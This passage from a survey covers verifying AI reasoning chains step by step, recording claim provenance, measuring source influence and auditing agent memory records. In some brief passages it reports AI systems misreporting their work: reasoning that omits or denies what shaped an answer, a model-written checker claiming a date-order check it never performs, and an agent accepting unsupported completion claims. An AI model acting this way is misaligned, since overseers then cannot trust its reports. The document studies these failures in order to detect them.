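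Models identify premises fairly well. On four sets of maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of them, although 19% to 30% of the steps it named were not premises. Mukherjee and colleagues consider missing a premise much worse than adding one, because a valid step may look unsupported without all its premises. A missed premise also breaks the path the program follows to trace errors. Asking about every pair of steps separately required more computation and gave worse results, because models then named indirect premises, such as A for D2.

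To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve maths problems, and sampled solutions with right and wrong answers. They also had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. Another model, o1-preview, labelled the premises and errors. The researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

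The table shows how often two models classified steps correctly in wrong solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | Context | Correct steps | Native errors | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

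Much of the gain on propagated errors probably comes from the third stage, where the model no longer has to track earlier errors. The program still depends on the model to find the native error first.

Restricting the context also makes models reject more correct steps, especially small models. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on fully correct solutions fell from 91% to 51%, which made the model worse overall with PARC than without it. GPT-4o's accuracy on fully correct solutions fell from 99% to 92%.

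Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. Using PARC, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but only 65% in solutions with natural errors. This is a reason for caution about ClaimTrees, where every error is planted.

### Carrying the doubt forward

PARC passes or fails each step. ARES, the method of You and colleagues, instead gives each derived claim a score that reflects doubts about the claims before it. It needs a confidence for each base claim and an *entailment model*, which supplies the entailment scores *E*. The procedure is:

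1. Include each base claim at random, with a probability equal to the confidence in it.
2. Use the entailment model to score the first derived claim against the included claims, and record the score.
3. Include that derived claim with a probability equal to its score.
4. Do the same for each later derived claim, using whatever the draw has included so far.
5. Repeat the whole procedure many times and average the scores recorded for each claim.

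A claim with a score of 0 is never available to later steps as a premise, and one with a score of 0.9 is available in nine draws out of ten.

The average estimates the claim's *stability score*. For the *k*-th derived claim, the exact score is

τₖ = Σ Pr(α) × *E*(*C*(α), *C*ₙ₊ₖ),

where *n* is the number of base claims, α is one possible selection of the earlier claims, *C*(α) is the set of claims it includes, and the sum covers all selections. For the base claims, Pr(α) is the product of *p*ᵢ for every claim included and 1 − *p*ᵢ for every claim left out. In symbols, each claim contributes *p*ᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ), where αᵢ is 1 for an included claim and 0 otherwise. The paper's equation 4 has αᵢ as the last exponent too, which seems to be a misprint, because the algorithm draws claims as described here.

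Take the confidences from the pump example: 0.98 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.99 for C, 0.95 for the step to D1 and 0.97 for the step to D2. Suppose also that the entailment score drops to 0.1 when a premise is missing. A and B are both present in 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of draws, so

τ(D1) = 0.931 × 0.95 + 0.069 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89.

D1 is therefore available in about 89% of draws, and D1 and C together in about 88.2%, so

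τ(D2) = 0.882 × 0.97 + 0.118 × 0.1 ≈ 0.87.

This is slightly above the 0.85 from multiplying the five confidences, because D2 keeps a score of 0.1 when a premise is missing.

A real entailment model might give D2 a high score even without D1. In nearly 5% of draws, A, B and C are all present but D1 is not. A capable model could then infer D2 directly from the three sources, repeating the assumption about the valve that kept D1 out. If it scored D2 at 0.9 in those draws, D2's final score would be about 0.90.

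### What the guarantee covers

With *k* earlier claims there are 2ᵏ possible selections, so ARES samples them instead of going through them all. You and colleagues prove that, for *m* derived claims, every estimated score is within ε of the exact score with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

*N* = ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²).

For the pump's two derived claims, with ε and δ both 0.05, this is ln(80) / 0.005 ≈ 876.4, or 877 samples. Checking a hundred times as many derived claims would only about double the number of samples, to 1,798. Halving ε instead would quadruple the original number.

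The program needs less computation in practice because it never repeats a question. The pump example has only 24 different questions, eight for D1 (one for each selection of base claims) and 16 for D2 (one for each selection of earlier claims). In the experiments, ARES needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number of samples.

The guarantee covers the estimate of the score and holds even if the entailment model is wrong. In the experiments, that model was a language model choosing one of seven labels, which the researchers converted to numbers, with "very likely" as 1, "likely" as 0.8, "somewhat likely" as 0.6, and so on down to 0. Nobody had measured whether "likely" inferences hold 80% of the time. On this scale the step to D1 can't score 0.95. D1's score would be 0.94 if the model chose "very likely" and 0.75 if it chose "likely". More samples would make the estimate of either score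 more precise, but could not show which score is right.

The base claims can cause the same problem. If the store holds B*, the drifted version of the bulletin, at the same 0.95 confidence, D1's score rises from 0.89 to 0.94. The guarantee covers both scores, but only the lower one comes from an accurate base claim.

### Long artificial chains and ordinary ones

With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES reached a macro-F1 of 90.3% on ClaimTrees, compared with 62.8% for the whole-chain judge. Its advantage grew with the length of the chain. In this comparison, ARES always included every base claim:

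| Steps in the chain | Whole-chain judge | ARES |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

The results on more natural material were mixed. PRMBench is a set of maths solutions in which a verifier must find every wrong step, not just the first, according to *GPRM* (2026). ARES scored 0.640 on it and the plain judge 0.643, which is no real difference, but the text of the paper describes ARES as the best method on this set. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the entailment model, the judge scored 0.675 and ARES 0.636.

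On DeltaBench, which contains long chains about science, coding and general reasoning, ARES scored 0.708 with GPT-4o-mini and the judge scored 0.381. Scoring each step against all the earlier ones, without removing doubtful claims, gave 0.699, so most of ARES's advantage over the judge came from checking steps one at a time.

You and colleagues suggest that natural chains contain few propagated errors, and that annotators don't always label them. If so, we can learn little from PRMBench about how ARES would perform on a store whose claims the system reuses many times. The PRMBench results do suggest that the method is not worth running on every maths solution.

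Stronger judges may also need less help. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) cites results from Hard2Verify, a set of solutions with human labels for each step. GPT-5 reached a balanced F1 of 0.858 on this set with a simple prompt, while the best process reward models reached between 0.35 and 0.60.

### Finding where the mistake began

PARC and ARES judge a step by what comes before it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistake can look reasonable at first and cause a visible problem only later. Suppose the system assumes that all the plant's T-40 pumps were built in 2015, and several steps later uses a delivery note for one built in 2019. A verifier working forwards may reject the step with the delivery note, even though the mistake was the earlier assumption.

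The PRO method checks each part of a chain both as a conclusion from what precedes it and as a premise for what follows. If a part passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits it into smaller steps and checks again. A language model then lists up to five possible origins of the error. PRO rewrites each one to see whether the inconsistency disappears, and chooses among them based on the results.

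Wang and colleagues compared PRO with PARC and a whole-chain judge on 400 school maths solutions from ProcessBench, in which people had marked the first error. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located the error in 68% of faulty solutions, PARC in 58% and the judge in 46%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO and the judge each located it in 81%, and PARC in 78%. PARC also did worse than the judge with Llama 3.3 70B. Checking steps against their premises therefore doesn't help every model, although the judge's figures came from the benchmark's leaderboard, so the conditions may have differed.

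All the methods did much worse on 450 chains of medical reasoning, where none located more than 45% of the first errors. The judge that located the most also approved only a third of the correct chains. A wrong diagnosis can make every later statement medically plausible, and errors in a research report are probably more like that than like arithmetic slips.

### Steps that rest on documents

Maths dominates this research because its steps are easy to check. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) introduces a test for reasoning over supplied texts. A step counts as faithful if each of its claims is directly supported by the texts or follows validly from them. Ten models answered questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia passages or drawing conclusions from a short exam passage. People then labelled 2,044 steps in 437 of the resulting chains.

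Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. A test that checked only final answers would count all of these as successes, and a system that stored the intermediate claims would keep the bad ones too.

In the exam questions, 34% of the unfaithful steps were *overreaching claims*, which turn a possibility into a certainty or drop a qualification, as B* does with the bulletin. In the Wikipedia questions, the most common fault was a claim that none of the passages supported, at 46%.

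The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.81, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.79. Pham and colleagues chose chains on which three model judges had disagreed. Judges should therefore do better on ordinary chains, and the 49.5% may not apply to those chains.

Giving the judge a list of error types to look for raised Gemma-4-31B's F1 from 0.69 to 0.78 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.69 to 0.75. Judging one step at a time gave no consistent benefit, as Gemma's F1 fell to 0.67 and Qwen's rose slightly to 0.76. This result doesn't count against PARC or ARES, because the judge still saw all the earlier steps, including the wrong ones. Running either method on these chains would be more informative than another test on maths.

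*SAFE* (2026) trains a verifier for similar questions, using 11,515 examples of single steps. In one case, a model that checked its own work extracted a date of death before linking a film to its director, and then lost track of the requirement that the answer be a film title. SAFE's verifier caught the missing link at the first step.

Other methods use the results of their checks to correct the chain. *LogicTrack* (2026) translates each step into formal logic and backtracks at the first one that fails. *VeryTrace* (2026) makes the model state the premises of every step, checks what it can mechanically, and uses a language model to check the rest. If the finished chain is invalid, the model receives a report of the errors and repairs the faulty part. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) checks the chain while the model is still writing it. Its checks take little compute and don't need another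 model, but they can't establish whether a solution "starts from valid premises".

Open-ended research remains largely untested step by step. GRACE includes only questions that the supplied passages can answer, whereas a research agent has to find its own sources and decide when it has enough. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) labels the steps of tool-using agents, and compares labels that carry errors forward with labels assigned to each step independently. But there seems to be no comparable set of labelled inferences from long, source-based reports.

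### A tool for inspecting chains

Until verifiers improve, people will have to review what they flag. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for doing so. It splits a chain into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and uses PARC's method to find their premises. It then checks facts by searching the web, and checks logic by translating each step into formal statements that the program Z3 tests for consistency.

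The user sees the whole chain as a line of circles, with red arcs running from faulty steps to the later steps they affect. In a more detailed view, a green circle with a red outline marks a step that looks right but depends on an error. Clicking on a faulty step shows its premises or the evidence for and against it.

ReasonDiag flags anything doubtful, including claims on which the web sources conflict and steps that rely on unstated assumptions. It would probably flag D1, which is useful, but also many steps that leave out something obvious. On 13 chains from DeltaBench, it found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a plain prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct, so its F1 was higher (0.47 against 0.39). Chen and colleagues argue that a missed error harms a user more than a false alarm does. That is plausible when the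 user is checking one important chain, but less plausible when they are checking hundreds.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but only 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread, partly because the lines overlap in dense chains. Everyone used the tool, so the ratings don't measure how much better it is than reading the plain text. A second tool, *ReasoningLens* (2026), comes with a test set of 130 chains with planted errors at known locations.

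One participant examined a chain in which DeepSeek-R1 had to find the Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 baseball season and report his at bats. He followed the links back from the wrong answer to a step where the model gave statistics from memory and added that it wasn't sure. Later steps repeated these statistics as established facts, although the model had found no new evidence.

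## Recording what each claim rests on

The ReasonDiag user could trace the wrong baseball answer because a model had read the finished chain and inferred which steps relied on which. Such inferences can be wrong. A system that records these links as it works has less to infer afterwards, though it can't record some of them.

To trace D2 (the operator must inspect this pump every year) back to its sources, a stranger needs the exact wording of every claim on the way, the premises of every derived claim, and the passage and edition behind every base claim. The record should also show who or what approved each inference, since a model's opinion that nobody fitted a valve deserves less trust than a mechanic's. If a claim can be reached in several ways, the record has to keep them separate, which database researchers worked out how to do long before anyone needed it for language models.

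### Provenance in databases

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for the result of a database query. *Why-provenance* explains why a particular row appears in the result by listing its *witnesses*. A witness is a set of stored rows that is enough, on its own, for the query to produce that row, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would be enough. *Where-provenance* is the place from which the query copied a value.

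Suppose again that a service firm has published its own bulletin, B′, about old T-40 pumps. D1 (this pump has no shut-off valve) then has two minimal witnesses, {A, B} and {A, B′}. These resemble the minimal passages that Lin and colleagues extract with BLIP. But a query follows fixed rules, so a witness accounts for its result, whereas a model can give the right answer from an irrelevant sentence.

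Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turned such lists into algebra. Every source gets a letter. Multiplication combines premises that one derivation needs together, and addition separates alternative derivations:

D1 = A·B + A·B′.

D2 needs D1 and C, so its polynomial is A·B·C + A·B′·C. A *semiring* is a set of values that one can add and multiply by most of the usual rules, though not necessarily subtract or divide. The same polynomial answers different questions depending on the values and the meaning of the two operations:

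- **Does D1 survive the loss of B?** Let 1 mean available and 0 unavailable, and read + as "or" and · as "and". With B at 0 and the others at 1, the result is 1·0 + 1·1 = 1, so D1 survives. With A at 0, it doesn't.
- **How many derivations does D1 have?** Set every letter to 1 and use ordinary arithmetic: 1·1 + 1·1 = 2.
- **What is the quickest way to recheck it?** Read · as "add the times" and + as "take the smaller". If A takes 10 minutes to check, B 5 and B′ 30, the answer is the smaller of 15 and 40 minutes.

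If the service firm copied the maker's table, B′ and B are the same source. The record should then have B in both places, which gives A·B + A·B = 2·A·B. D1 still has two derivations, but both fail if B does. The copying can't be detected from the algebra, but once someone finds it and corrects the record, the algebra applies the correction to every later claim.

To calculate a probability from the polynomial, a program has to treat the two terms as overlapping events, because both derivations can be right at once and both use A. With A at 0.98 and each bulletin at 0.95, ordinary arithmetic gives 1.86, which is above the maximum probability of 1.

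A more serious problem for AI systems is that a polynomial contains only the premises that somebody recorded. Here it lacks V, the premise that nobody fitted a valve later. With V included,

D1 = A·B·V + A·B′·V = A·V·(B + B′).

The factored form shows that the second bulletin protects D1 only against the loss of B. Every derivation also includes V, which no source supports. If the system leaves V out of the record and an invoice for a valve kit later appears, nothing in the record connects the invoice to D1. Truth maintenance systems, which withdraw conclusions when their premises fail, depend on the same information.

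### A vocabulary for the links

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV-DM, the data model of its provenance standard, W3C PROV. The model has *entities*, such as documents and claims; *activities*, which use and produce entities; and *agents*, the people, organisations or programs responsible. In PROV, an inference step is an activity that used the entities A and B and generated the entity D1, with the language model as the agent. Other relations record that one entity derives from another or is a revision of it.

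PROV can therefore describe how D1 came about, but it has no relation for B being a good reason to believe something, or for two claims that can't both be true. Wang and colleagues add both in their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*. Their vocabulary has nine relations in four families. Three come from PROV, four are stronger versions of PROV relations, and support and contradiction are new.

| Family | Relation | Pump example | How to establish it |
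|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | The bulletin is a good reason to believe that old T-40s left the factory without a valve | Read both texts |
| | Contradict | A photograph of a fitted valve and D1 can't both be right | Read both texts |
| | Invalidate | After a mechanic reports a valve, no later step may use D1 as a premise | Read both texts, and compare dates and authority |
| Content derivation | Derive | The system made a stored claim by rewording the bulletin | Check whether one text is a transformation of the other |
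| Causal dependence | Trigger | A leak alarm made the system look up the pump | Remove the alarm and rerun, unless the software started the step itself |
| | Depend-on | The model number in the plant record determined the search terms | Change the number and rerun |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The software gave the inference step ten passages | Read the log |
| | Generate | The inference step produced D1 | Read the log |
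| | Update | A new inspection date replaced the old one in the same place in memory | Read the log, or match the entries |

The order of events is deliberately not a relation. If the system opened the safety rule just before it wrote D1, that is no evidence that D1 depends on the rule.

Unlike the polynomial, these support links don't record which pieces of evidence are used together. Each link runs from one piece of evidence to one claim, so links from A, B and B′ to D1 don't show whether D1 needs all three or only A and either bulletin. To determine which claims are still supported without B, a system also has to group the links by derivation.

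### Support, derivation and influence

Most of the trouble comes from records with a single kind of link, usually labelled "source".

Suppose a forum post complains that T-40 pumps are "nothing but trouble", and the model recommends yearly inspection only when the post is among its passages. The post changed the answer but gives no reason to think that the safety rule applies. The record should show that the step used the post and depended on it, but should not include a support link. If "source" is the only available label, the operator will see the post listed as grounds for a legal duty.

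A claim can also be derived from a source that does not support it. The system made B* ("T-40 pumps have no shut-off valve") by rewording the bulletin, so a derivation link from B to B* is correct. A support link would be wrong, because the bulletin covers only pumps built before 2017. Someone who sees that B* came from the bulletin may assume that the bulletin supports it, so even a reader who checks the record can miss the drift.

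In the opposite case, the model writes a claim from trained memory and then adds a citation to the bulletin. If the bulletin backs up the claim, a support link is correct, because support depends only on the two texts. The record should have no derivation link, since the model didn't get the claim from the bulletin.

Some causes lead a system to a conclusion without supporting it. For example, a false note in memory that this pump leaked yesterday might prompt the system to look up the inspection rules, and it then derives D2 properly from A, B, C and V. D2 is still supported when the note turns out to be false, so a system that withdrew everything the note had prompted would discard a sound conclusion. But the causal link should stay on record, because an investigator who suspects that someone planted the note would need it.

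Wang and colleagues handle these different needs by keeping one full graph and filtering it. Their *evidence view* keeps the support and derivation families and drops the causal and procedural links. It also adds "support candidates", which mark places where content could have flowed from evidence to a claim but nobody has judged whether the evidence supports it. In their worked example, the view keeps 7 of 20 links and adds 4 candidates, one of which shows that a discredited memory item may have reached the final answer. The full graph can't be reconstructed from the evidence view alone, because two runs that used different tools and ordered their steps differently can have the same view.

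### Logged, judged and declared links

Wang and colleagues call a link in the record instrumented if it comes from the software that runs the agent, inferred if it comes from somebody's later judgment, and declared if it comes from the model's own account. The source of a link determines how much trust it deserves.

The software can log that a step received ten passages and produced claim D1, but not that eight of the passages made no difference, because that requires running the step again without them. It also can't log whether the passages support D1, since a person or a model has to read the texts and decide. A citation that the model writes is a declared link, the weakest kind.

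A log of what the model received, even one that records every token, does not show which parts of that input mattered. For engineers who want an auditable agent, the survey recommends logging whole steps and using the rest of the budget for the ability to replay runs and a fixed procedure for judging support.

The system should also keep declared links alongside judged ones, because a checker that overwrites the model's citations destroys the evidence of two kinds of mismatch. If the model cites the safety rule for D1 and the checker finds no support there, that is a citation error. If the checker finds that the plant record supports a claim but the model didn't cite it for that claim, that is an attribution gap.

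Nobody seems to have tested a complete record of this kind. Among 25 benchmark entries, Wang and colleagues found none that covers the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer and any repairs. No benchmark family supplies correct labels for more than two of the nine relations, and most that supply any cover only one. Citation tests, for example, label support, and debugging tests label the step responsible for a failure. None scores whether a system used its record to repair a mistake.

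The survey found its 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no independent second coder checked the ratings, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside its catalogue. But the gap isn't surprising, because the correct record of a run is hard to define. Annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency, so scoring a system against one official graph partly measures whether it shares one annotator's habits. The survey suggests accepting any of several defensible graphs, scoring each link by how many annotators included it, or comparing only the links necessary to explain the output. Evaluators can also search the record for claims that the system used after something had invalidated them, which requires no answer key.

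### Measuring influence by taking documents away

The obvious way to test whether a document affected an answer is to remove it and ask the question again. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) does this on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions typically require facts from two Wikipedia articles. It also measures whether the answer is right and whether the citations match the articles that the benchmark's annotators marked as containing the evidence. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, received ten retrieved passages per question and could cite two.

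On 7,405 questions, the model gave the right answer 53.53% of the time, and its citations scored 71.55%. Faizan and Alharthi take the difference as evidence that a model can handle its sources well and still answer badly. That is plausible, but the two figures are scored differently. Each answer is marked right or wrong, while the citation score is an average F1 that gives partial credit for finding one of two articles. The citation score also compares only article titles, so it doesn't show that the passage supports the answer.

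Ideally, they would measure influence from the model's probabilities. For question *q*, documents *R* and a single document *r*, the target is

influence(*r*) = *D*(*p*(· | *q*, *R*) ‖ *p*(· | *q*, *R* without *r*)),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if removing *r* leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. Their software didn't expose the probabilities, so they compared the texts instead:

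φ(*r*) = 0.8Δₐ + 0.2Δ꜀.

Here Δₐ is the fraction of distinct words across the two answers that appear in only one of them, and Δ꜀ is the same fraction for the cited documents. If half the distinct words appear in both answers and the citations stay the same, φ is 0.4.

The paper proves that when the model gives one word nearly all the probability at each step and always picks the most likely word, a changed answer implies a real shift in the probabilities. But the probabilities can also shift without changing the answer. If removing a document lowers the probability of the chosen word from 0.9 to 0.6, and the only alternative rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the model still writes the same word. φ is then zero, even though the divergence is about 0.23 (the paper gives 0.092, which seems to be an arithmetic slip).

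Removing each of ten documents in turn means running the model 11 times per question, so Faizan and Alharthi skipped this measurement in the full test. They report it for one question, which asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were of the same nationality. The model correctly answered that they were and cited the two right articles. By this measure, one cited article and seven uncited ones counted as influential. The other cited article fell below the threshold and received the label "hallucinated citation".

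That label is misleading. The article is one of the two that the answer needs, so it supports the answer whatever its influence was. Its influence may not have been weak, either. The threshold is normally the median score for the question, so about half the documents count as influential by design. The mean score here was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so none of the ten documents can have scored much below 0.65. Removing almost any document changed the answer's wording a great deal, so the experiment can't distinguish documents that changed the content from those whose removal only changed the phrasing. Replacing each document with neutral text of the same length would have been a useful control.

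ProvenAI is a clear design for measuring the gap between citation and influence, but it doesn't show how common the gap is. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment with planted fragments is better evidence that the sources a system cites can differ from those that influence it, because it tested many claims and had a control condition.

Removing one document at a time can also miss the influence of sources that can substitute for each other. The polynomial for D1 is A·B + A·B′, so removing B leaves A·B′, and removing B′ leaves A·B. The answer stays the same both times, so each bulletin appears to have no influence, although D1 would fail if both were removed. Well-documented facts will therefore tend to look as if no source mattered. ContextCite, a method that Faizan and Alharthi discuss, removes random combinations of passages and fits a simple model to the results. Some combinations will lack both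 bulletins, which reveals their joint effect, but the method requires more runs.

### Whether written reasoning reports what shaped the answer

Wang and colleagues class a reasoning model's chain of thought as a declared record of influence. The chain is available without extra work, but it is text that the model produced, and nobody has observed that its steps caused the answer.

An experimenter can test a chain of reasoning by adding a hint to the question that suggests a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, conclude from earlier research that the written reasoning of sophisticated models is often unfaithful, and that models may even deny relying on information they demonstrably used. That research dates from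 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't settle how often this happens in today's models. Until someone has tested a given model, its written reasoning shouldn't count as evidence of what influenced its answers.

The reasoning may still be a good argument. Suppose the forum post swayed the model towards yearly inspection, and the model then wrote out the derivation from A, B, C and V without mentioning the post. The derivation doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer, but anyone can check whether the premises entail D2. Bowers and Ludäscher base their proposal on this separation. A model may find its answer in any way, provided that it also supplies evidence that others can verify without trusting the model.

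Their clearest example is whether *N* = 474,397,531 is prime. The model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) first answered only "yes", then wrote a short program, and then produced a Pratt certificate. The certificate gives the prime factors of *N* − 1, here 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and a number *a*. When divided by *N*, *a* raised to the power *N* − 1 must leave remainder 1, and *a* raised to the power (*N* − 1)/*p* must not, for each prime factor *p*. Checking this is routine and doesn't depend on how the model found *a*. Finally, the model turned the certificate into a proof that Lean could check.

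Few claims in a research report have such a certificate. For D1, the nearest equivalent would be a photograph of the pump.

### What an audit trail can prove

A complete log can show which documents the software gave to each step, which tools ran, and what text came out. If the system can replay the run, an auditor can also test whether the output changes without a particular document. Neither the log nor the replay shows that a source was right or that an inference was valid. Salas (2026) makes this point in *Correct Is Not Governed* about his own system, MATRIX, which keeps a permanent ledger of an agent's decisions, tasks and evidence. He notes that if a model picks the wrong policy, the ledger accurately records the wrong choice.

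A ledger can, however, stop an agent from certifying its own work. In one of Salas's tests, two systems received the same six claims that a task was complete. One claim lacked the required evidence. The ordinary agent accepted all six, while MATRIX kept the unsupported task open. The benefit depends on the rules for what counts as evidence. In another test, on material prepared separately from the rules, a completeness rule caught every incomplete file but also blocked every complete one.

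The checks on a record can also be wrong. In a second example from Bowers and Ludäscher, a model read 164 pages of legal briefs and produced a map of 40 arguments with 92 links between them. It then wrote a program to verify the map. The program confirms that every link connects two arguments on the map. It also reports that it verified the order of the filings, but the code printed in the paper never compares dates, so it would report success whatever the order was. An auditor who read only the output would have been misled, and readers can see the fault only because the paper includes the code.

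A log is also weak evidence to an outsider if its owner can edit it. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. An unprotected log is acceptable when engineers are debugging their own agent, but not when a regulator or customer has to rely on it. Signing the log or depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of it with someone else makes later changes detectable, but doesn't show whether a support link was correct when it was recorded.

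The work required depends on the kind of link. Logging steps takes fairly little, replaying them multiplies the number of model runs, and judging support takes either more model calls or people's time. Detailed logs are also a risk because they can contain passwords, private messages and confidential documents. Deleting that material protects people but may remove what an auditor would want to see. The survey suggests fingerprinting only the structure of the record, meaning its claims, links and order, which would reveal deletions without disclosing the contents.

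When something changes, recorded dependencies make up for some of the work of recording them. In Salas's test of a policy change, they reduced the number of repeated tasks from 18 to 3 over three runs. Redoing everything would have been just as correct, and safer if the record had missed a dependency. The tests were small, and Salas wrote them himself.

A useful record for the pump would need only the three passages with their editions, the two inference steps with their premises, and a line marking V as an unchecked assumption. Keeping this record takes far less work than replaying every step with each document left out in turn, and the operator can consult it when the invoice for a valve kit arrives.

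## What happens to inferences when they are stored and reused

A full provenance record is useful to an operator investigating one pump, but an agent starting a new task usually works from something much shorter. An agent that runs for weeks can't keep every past conversation and document in the model's input, so a language model condenses them into *memory records*, typically a sentence or two each. When a later task begins, the software searches these records and gives the model the best matches. The model tends to treat these matches as facts and may base new records on them.

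When an agent writes a memory record, it makes an inference, with its history as the premises and the record as the conclusion. This step can change the content, as when "this pump left the factory without a valve" becomes "this pump has no valve". It can also preserve the content but lose its status. For example, the agent may note "Assumption: nobody has fitted a valve to this pump", while a later record contains only "Nobody has fitted a valve to this pump". The later record presents the assumption as a fact.

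### Comparing memories with the history behind them

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, used their framework, DerivAudit, to measure how often the content is wrong in memory records that programs wrote from long conversations. They took 400 unedited records, 200 each from the LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium collections. Each record cited passages in the conversation.

Model judges assessed every record twice, first with only the cited passages, then with those plus up to 12 passages that a keyword search had found in the earlier conversation. Liu and Zhao excluded anything that came after the program wrote the record. They also didn't count older memory records as independent evidence, because those came from the same conversation.

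The judges split each record into its *obligations*, meaning everything that has to be true for the record to be true. For example, the record "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence for the move, the job and the causal link between them. A record counted as supported only if the evidence supported every obligation.

The cited passages did not adequately support 42.5% of the LoCoMo records and 51.0% of the HaluMem-Medium records. The wider history supported about 60% of these, leaving 17% and 21% of the two collections unsupported. A system that deleted every record with inadequate citations would therefore delete about three supported records for every two unsupported ones.

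The second view was still a search, so it could miss a relevant passage. Liu and Zhao treated a record as unresolved if it lacked support and the search had hit its limit. The labels came from two separate runs of a language model, with another model settling disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

### True facts in a false combination

Many of the unsupported records in the paper's examples combine details that are true separately. One conversation mentions learning the violin and, in another exchange, playing the piano again for about four months. In the resulting record, Tim has been learning the violin for about four months. In another case, Sam was still learning to draw and was frustrated with his new phone, but in the record he is frustrated with his progress in drawing. In a third, Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has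 a supportive social network. In the record, she is already building the academy with the network's support.

The same thing could happen at the plant. If the history lists an inspection and a leak, both in May, a record might read "the pump leaked after its inspection". Both events happened, but the history doesn't give their order, and an engineer might start looking for a mistake by the inspector.

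Checking facts one at a time is a poor way to catch unsupported relations between them. Liu and Zhao built 512 test records, some of which contained such relations. Qwen3-30B-A3B detected 61% of these relations when it judged whole records, but only 16% when it judged separate claims. Gemma-4-31B's detection rate fell from 94% to zero. A verifier that sees only a list of claims can't detect a relation that the list leaves out.

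Seeing the whole record doesn't always help either. Liu and Zhao also varied whether the relevant evidence was in one place or spread over several passages. When it was spread out, Qwen detected only 9% of the invalid memories when it judged whole records, and 11% when the obligations were listed. They call this the *distributed-evidence paradox*. Sound memories often have to combine several passages, but having several relevant passages also makes an unsound combination look plausible.

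The length of the evidence and the distance between its parts don't fully explain the problem. When the researchers replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, Qwen's acceptance of the invalid memories fell from between 65% and 88%, depending on the method, to 10% or less. Qwen also usually detected when they removed the evidence for a valid memory. It apparently used the passages but accepted related material as support, much as Bonsai raised its score for a claim about a telescope's camera after finding the telescope.

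### What a check before storage lets through

Of the 400 natural records, 391 had a settled label: 313 were supported and 78 were not. Liu and Zhao had three models decide which of them to store. The last column below applies the earlier formula for the share of admitted claims that are right:

| Model | What it checked | Unsupported records admitted | Supported records kept | Supported share of the store |
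|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% | 81% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% | 82% |
| Qwen | Wider history and obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% | 83% |
| Gemma | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% | 83% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% | 84% |
| Gemma | Wider history and obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% | 86% |
| Llama | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% | 82% |
| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% | 81% |
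| Llama | Wider history and obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% | 82% |

Without a check, 80% of the stored records would be supported. The best of the nine settings raises that to 86%, and most raise it by only one to three points. Even with the wider history and a list of obligations, the models admitted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported records.

The wider history helped with sound memories that had poor citations. Gemma kept 58% of these when given only the citations and 96% when also given the history. But with the history, Gemma and Llama also admitted more unsupported records. Listing the obligations helped Gemma. Qwen also improved, but this could be due to chance because there were only 78 unsupported records. Liu and Zhao tuned Qwen's threshold for this test. At the default threshold, Qwen admitted 96% to 99% of the unsupported records.

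More checks can also make a verifier reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao added true details to the list the verifier had to check for each supported memory, without changing the memory or the evidence. With four extra details, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's hardly changed, although its confidence fell for almost every record. Liu and Zhao call the effect *accumulated verification noise*.

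Small independent errors can't explain a drop as large as Gemma's, because each extra detail would have to cause a rejection about 59% of the time. More likely, the extra details came from other memories of the same conversation, while the verifier had only the evidence for the original memory. If those passages didn't cover the extra details, a strict verifier could reasonably label the evidence insufficient, so the experiment may overstate the noise. In any case, a cautious system should list only the claims in the record itself.

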